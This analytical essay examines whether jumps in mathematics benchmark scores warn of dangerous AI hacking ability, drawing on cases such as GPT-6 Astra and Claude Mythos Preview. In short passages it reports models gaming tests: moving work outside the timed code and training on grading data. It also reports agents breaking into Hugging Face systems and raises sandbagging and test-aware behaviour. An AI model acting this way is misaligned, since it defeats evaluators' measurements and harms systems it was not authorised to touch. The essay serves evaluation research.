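A mathematics score is a poor substitute for testing directly whether a model meets OpenAI's most serious cyber rating, Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can qualify by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. It can also qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. An evaluator who sees a model do either can apply the rating without a theory of how reasoning carries over to hacking.

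GPT-6 Astra, the first model to receive a Critical rating, also shows how little warning a mathematics result may give. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Six days later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and several days of coding and hacking tests. It confirmed the rating on September 1.

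Anyone who had treated the ten proofs as a warning would have been right about Astra. But a lead of six days is much shorter than the 25 days OpenAI then spent on further tests and stronger safeguards before confirming the rating. The real lead could have been longer or shorter, because these are announcement dates and OpenAI may have had the proofs for weeks. The proofs also aren't a score, because, as Willison (2026) points out, OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had tried without success.

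OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and required its strictest security for work on Astra. It attributes these decisions to the direct evidence about Astra's hacking ability and to an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but it doesn't mention the proofs.

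Even a direct test needs an alarm set below the dangerous level, because models keep improving between tests. If the time horizon for hacking doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows by 56% in three months. An evaluator who tests every three months would have to set the alarm at no more than 64% of the dangerous horizon, or a model could stay below the alarm on one test and exceed the dangerous horizon before the next. With six months between tests, the limit would be 41%. Google's framework includes "alert thresholds" for this purpose and allows for more frequent tests if progress is shrinking the safety margin.

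### The case for general scores

Direct tests have many of the same weaknesses as general scores and cost more, which is the best argument for using general scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so the test could no longer measure the model's limits. OpenAI also worried that the training data might have contained the answers. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and had experts assess the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. Few outside organisations could afford to do this for every release.

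Anthropic had a similar problem with its tests of AI research when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, a model has to make another model's training run faster, and a fourfold speed-up counts as four to eight hours of expert work. Mythos Preview sped up the training about 52-fold. It passed all the thresholds set at four or eight hours and two of the three set at 40 hours. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff experience to conclude that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

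The scores also needed checking by hand. In some attempts at the speed-up test, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting test, it found the data used for grading and trained on them. Anthropic excluded attempts like these from the final scores, but a less careful evaluator could have overestimated the model's ability.

Poor elicitation causes the opposite error, a score that is too low. An outside tester gave Mythos Preview an unpublished research problem, and the model found four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had time for only a limited number of experiments, so the result is a lower bound. METR's comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists seven companies whose policies address elicitation, but even under such a policy, a test that ends too soon can still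 understate a model's ability.

General benchmarks take little enough compute to run on a model still in training. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw early signs that it would have very strong general abilities. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for harmful behaviour, before letting staff use a model widely. That use began on February 24, six weeks before Anthropic gave the model to outside partners. Further testing revealed the model's unusual hacking skill, and Anthropic decided against a general release. This is the clearest case of a developer running direct tests because of a general signal, early enough to act on the results, though Anthropic doesn't say whether mathematics was among the early signs.

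### The acceleration in Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic has also tried to turn general scores into a measure of how quickly its models are improving. In the Mythos Preview system card, it introduced its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It kept only the models that had set a new record for the company, plotted their scores against time, and fitted two straight lines that met at a chosen model, the breakpoint. The slope ratio is

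slope of the later line / slope of the earlier line.

A ratio of 1 means progress continued at the same pace, and a ratio of 2 means the pace doubled. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The ratio varies this much because the later line covers so little time. Suppose a company's models had been improving by 15 points a year, and its newest model scores 8 points more than the one released two months earlier. Over those two months, the pace is 48 points a year, or 3.2 times the old rate. If the line starts four months earlier, it includes 5 points of ordinary progress as well as the same jump, and the pace is 13 points in six months, or 26 points a year, about 1.7 times the old rate.

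Whether the pace had doubled by Anthropic's measure therefore depended on the choice of breakpoint. A ratio of 1.86 is just below the level in its policy, and 4.3 is more than twice that level. The score for Mythos Preview was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic considers the selection of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable set could make the jump look larger or smaller.

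Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration, for four reasons:

- Staff told interviewers that people had made the key advances without much help from AI. Anthropic did not publish the details, so outsiders can't check this.
- The slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, which earlier models might have sped up. It shows nothing about how much Mythos Preview will speed up later work.
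- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.
- Early reports that the model had made major discoveries by itself turned out to be overstated.

The third reason can be written as a formula if the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output. If a 40-fold gain in output doubles the pace of progress, the power is log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain then speeds up progress by a factor of 4 to the power 0.19, or about 1.3, which is well short of doubling. This result depends heavily on the power, which nobody has measured well.

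Outside analysts had little published data to work with. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest possible sign of acceleration, but notes that Epoch AI had not published an official score for Mythos Preview. A statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI wanted to convert Anthropic's index into time horizons for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, but had to read the values off a chart because Anthropic had published the index only in that form.

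Epoch AI's public index suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it was about 3 points behind the leading model. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, by less than a point. Anthropic's best public score rose 12.5 points in those six and a half months, a rate of 23 points a year, while the best score from any company kept rising at about 14 points a year. Each score is uncertain by about 2 to 3 points either way, so the first gap is about as large as the uncertainty and the second is much smaller. Still, the figures show how one company's progress can accelerate without any change in the industry's pace.

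Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, did not continue the jump. It scored only one point higher on the public index than Opus 4.6 had ten weeks earlier. It was weaker than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had had little time to use Mythos Preview in building it. The slope can't show whether the April jump was an early sign of the AI-assisted acceleration that METR estimated in October or had a separate cause.

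Growth in an index can also speed up before growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% that October. A six-month lead would be useful, but the data are too scattered to date either change precisely, and Epoch AI treats the two results as consistent with each other. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check, because the benchmarks with results for enough models are mostly in programming and mathematics.

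### When a rise in mathematics is informative

A mathematics score can give an early warning only if it has room to rise. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, with a slope of 0.1, a model that improves from 165 to 175 on the index goes from 97% to 99% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130, which could easily be noise. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170, the same model goes from 38% to 62%, which would be obvious.

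FrontierMath Erdős started with this kind of headroom, since all its problems were unsolved. Epoch AI reports every result, including failures, which makes the score more useful than a list of successes. Epoch AI expects people to publish solutions, which will eventually end up in models' training data and make the score less reliable.

A rise in a model's mathematics score is a stronger warning if its scores in software, science and unfamiliar games rise at the same time. The most likely explanation is then an improvement in general ability, which would probably help with hacking too. Astra fits this pattern, because its advances in mathematics, coding and hacking became known within about a week of each other. If only mathematics improves, the developer has probably just trained the model more on mathematics, and skills specific to one test are unlikely to help with hacking.

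The training method matters for the same reason. Developers have an advantage over outsiders here because they can save a copy of the model before a round of mathematics training and test both versions on long computer tasks and hacking exercises. If both skills improve along with mathematics, further mathematics gains from the same method are a reason to expect further gains in those skills. In the repeat of the Qwen experiment, planning improved but tool use got worse, so a developer with that result should not treat its mathematics score as a sign of better agents. Developers have to repeat the check when the method changes.

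In codebreaking, mathematical ability is itself the dangerous capability, so it doesn't have to transfer to another skill. Some encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of Astra's ten results concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the lattice point nearest to a given location. Astra proved that even finding an approximate answer is hard in the worst case, which, if anything, supports the security of these methods. But a model that can prove such a result might also be able to look for weaknesses in real schemes, as Mythos Preview did with HAWK. A jump in research-level mathematics is therefore a good reason to have cryptographers test a model.

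### When the score misleads

Narrow training produces false alarms. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on similar problems, as TinyGSM did for school mathematics. A regulator who reacted to every such rise would soon learn to ignore them.

Mathematics scores are also unreliable for comparing close competitors, partly because correlations weaken when the models compared span a narrow range of ability. A regulator who could test only one of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 for hacking should not have chosen by USAMO score, since the model with the much higher score got less far in AISI's simulated attack.

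Mathematics scores also predict danger poorly when the harm depends on a skill that mathematics problems don't require. In 2025, models were far worse at using computers than at mathematics, partly because they often clicked in the wrong place. A warning based on mathematics scores would therefore have come too early for a fraud that required operating websites from screenshots. The opposite error is possible once models are good at mathematics, because a developer could then make a model much more dangerous by improving its clicking accuracy, without changing its mathematics score.

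Later training can change both a model's skills and what it will agree to do. In tests that tried to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and left other systems within reach. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra, the more capable model, was safer in these simulations, which is the opposite of what one would predict from a mathematics score. However, a model that recognised the trap might behave better in the test than in real use.

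Treating a low score as proof of safety is the most dangerous mistake. Opus 4.6 found crashes in Firefox despite its weak olympiad result, and developers can train even a small model to be persuasive. A low score may also come from a small computing budget or from a model deliberately underperforming. A missed danger may become apparent only after people have started using the model, which is worse than the unnecessary testing a false alarm causes.

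### Using a jump to prompt direct tests

It is sensible to test every model directly for dangerous abilities, whether or not its mathematics score has jumped. Evaluators can still save money by using the alarm to decide which models to test most thoroughly. In the invented example, they could give the 20 flagged models a full assessment and the other 80 a short direct test. If the short test caught half of the dangerous models among those 80, it would find one of the two that the alarm had missed.

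To define a jump, evaluators should compare a model with the trend for its release date, because nearly every new model beats older ones. They should also allow for measurement error. If the 90% interval for a score is plus or minus 3 points, a model exactly on the trend would appear at least 2 points above it about 14% of the time, but at least 5 points above it only about 0.3% of the time. Five points is roughly four months of progress on Epoch AI's general index. An index based only on mathematics would usually need a higher threshold, because it uses fewer benchmarks and is noisier.

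An early warning also has to cover models that the public can't use. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, but it isn't among the record-setting models on the public general index, which rose steadily that spring. Someone who watched only that index would have had no warning. Developers would have to run the comparison themselves during training and report the result to a regulator or an outside evaluator.

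Google's framework comes close to this rule. It requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, Google relies partly on general benchmarks to decide whether to repeat the assessment, and may add short versions of its direct tests. This approach could miss a later version that has learned to use new tools or to manipulate people while its general scores have barely moved. Making the short direct tests compulsory would cover that case.

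Compulsory tests for hacking and other dangerous abilities would also give developers much less reason to hide a model's mathematical ability. If expensive tests and delays followed only from a high mathematics score, a company could avoid them by using a smaller computing budget for its mathematics benchmarks or by not publishing the results.
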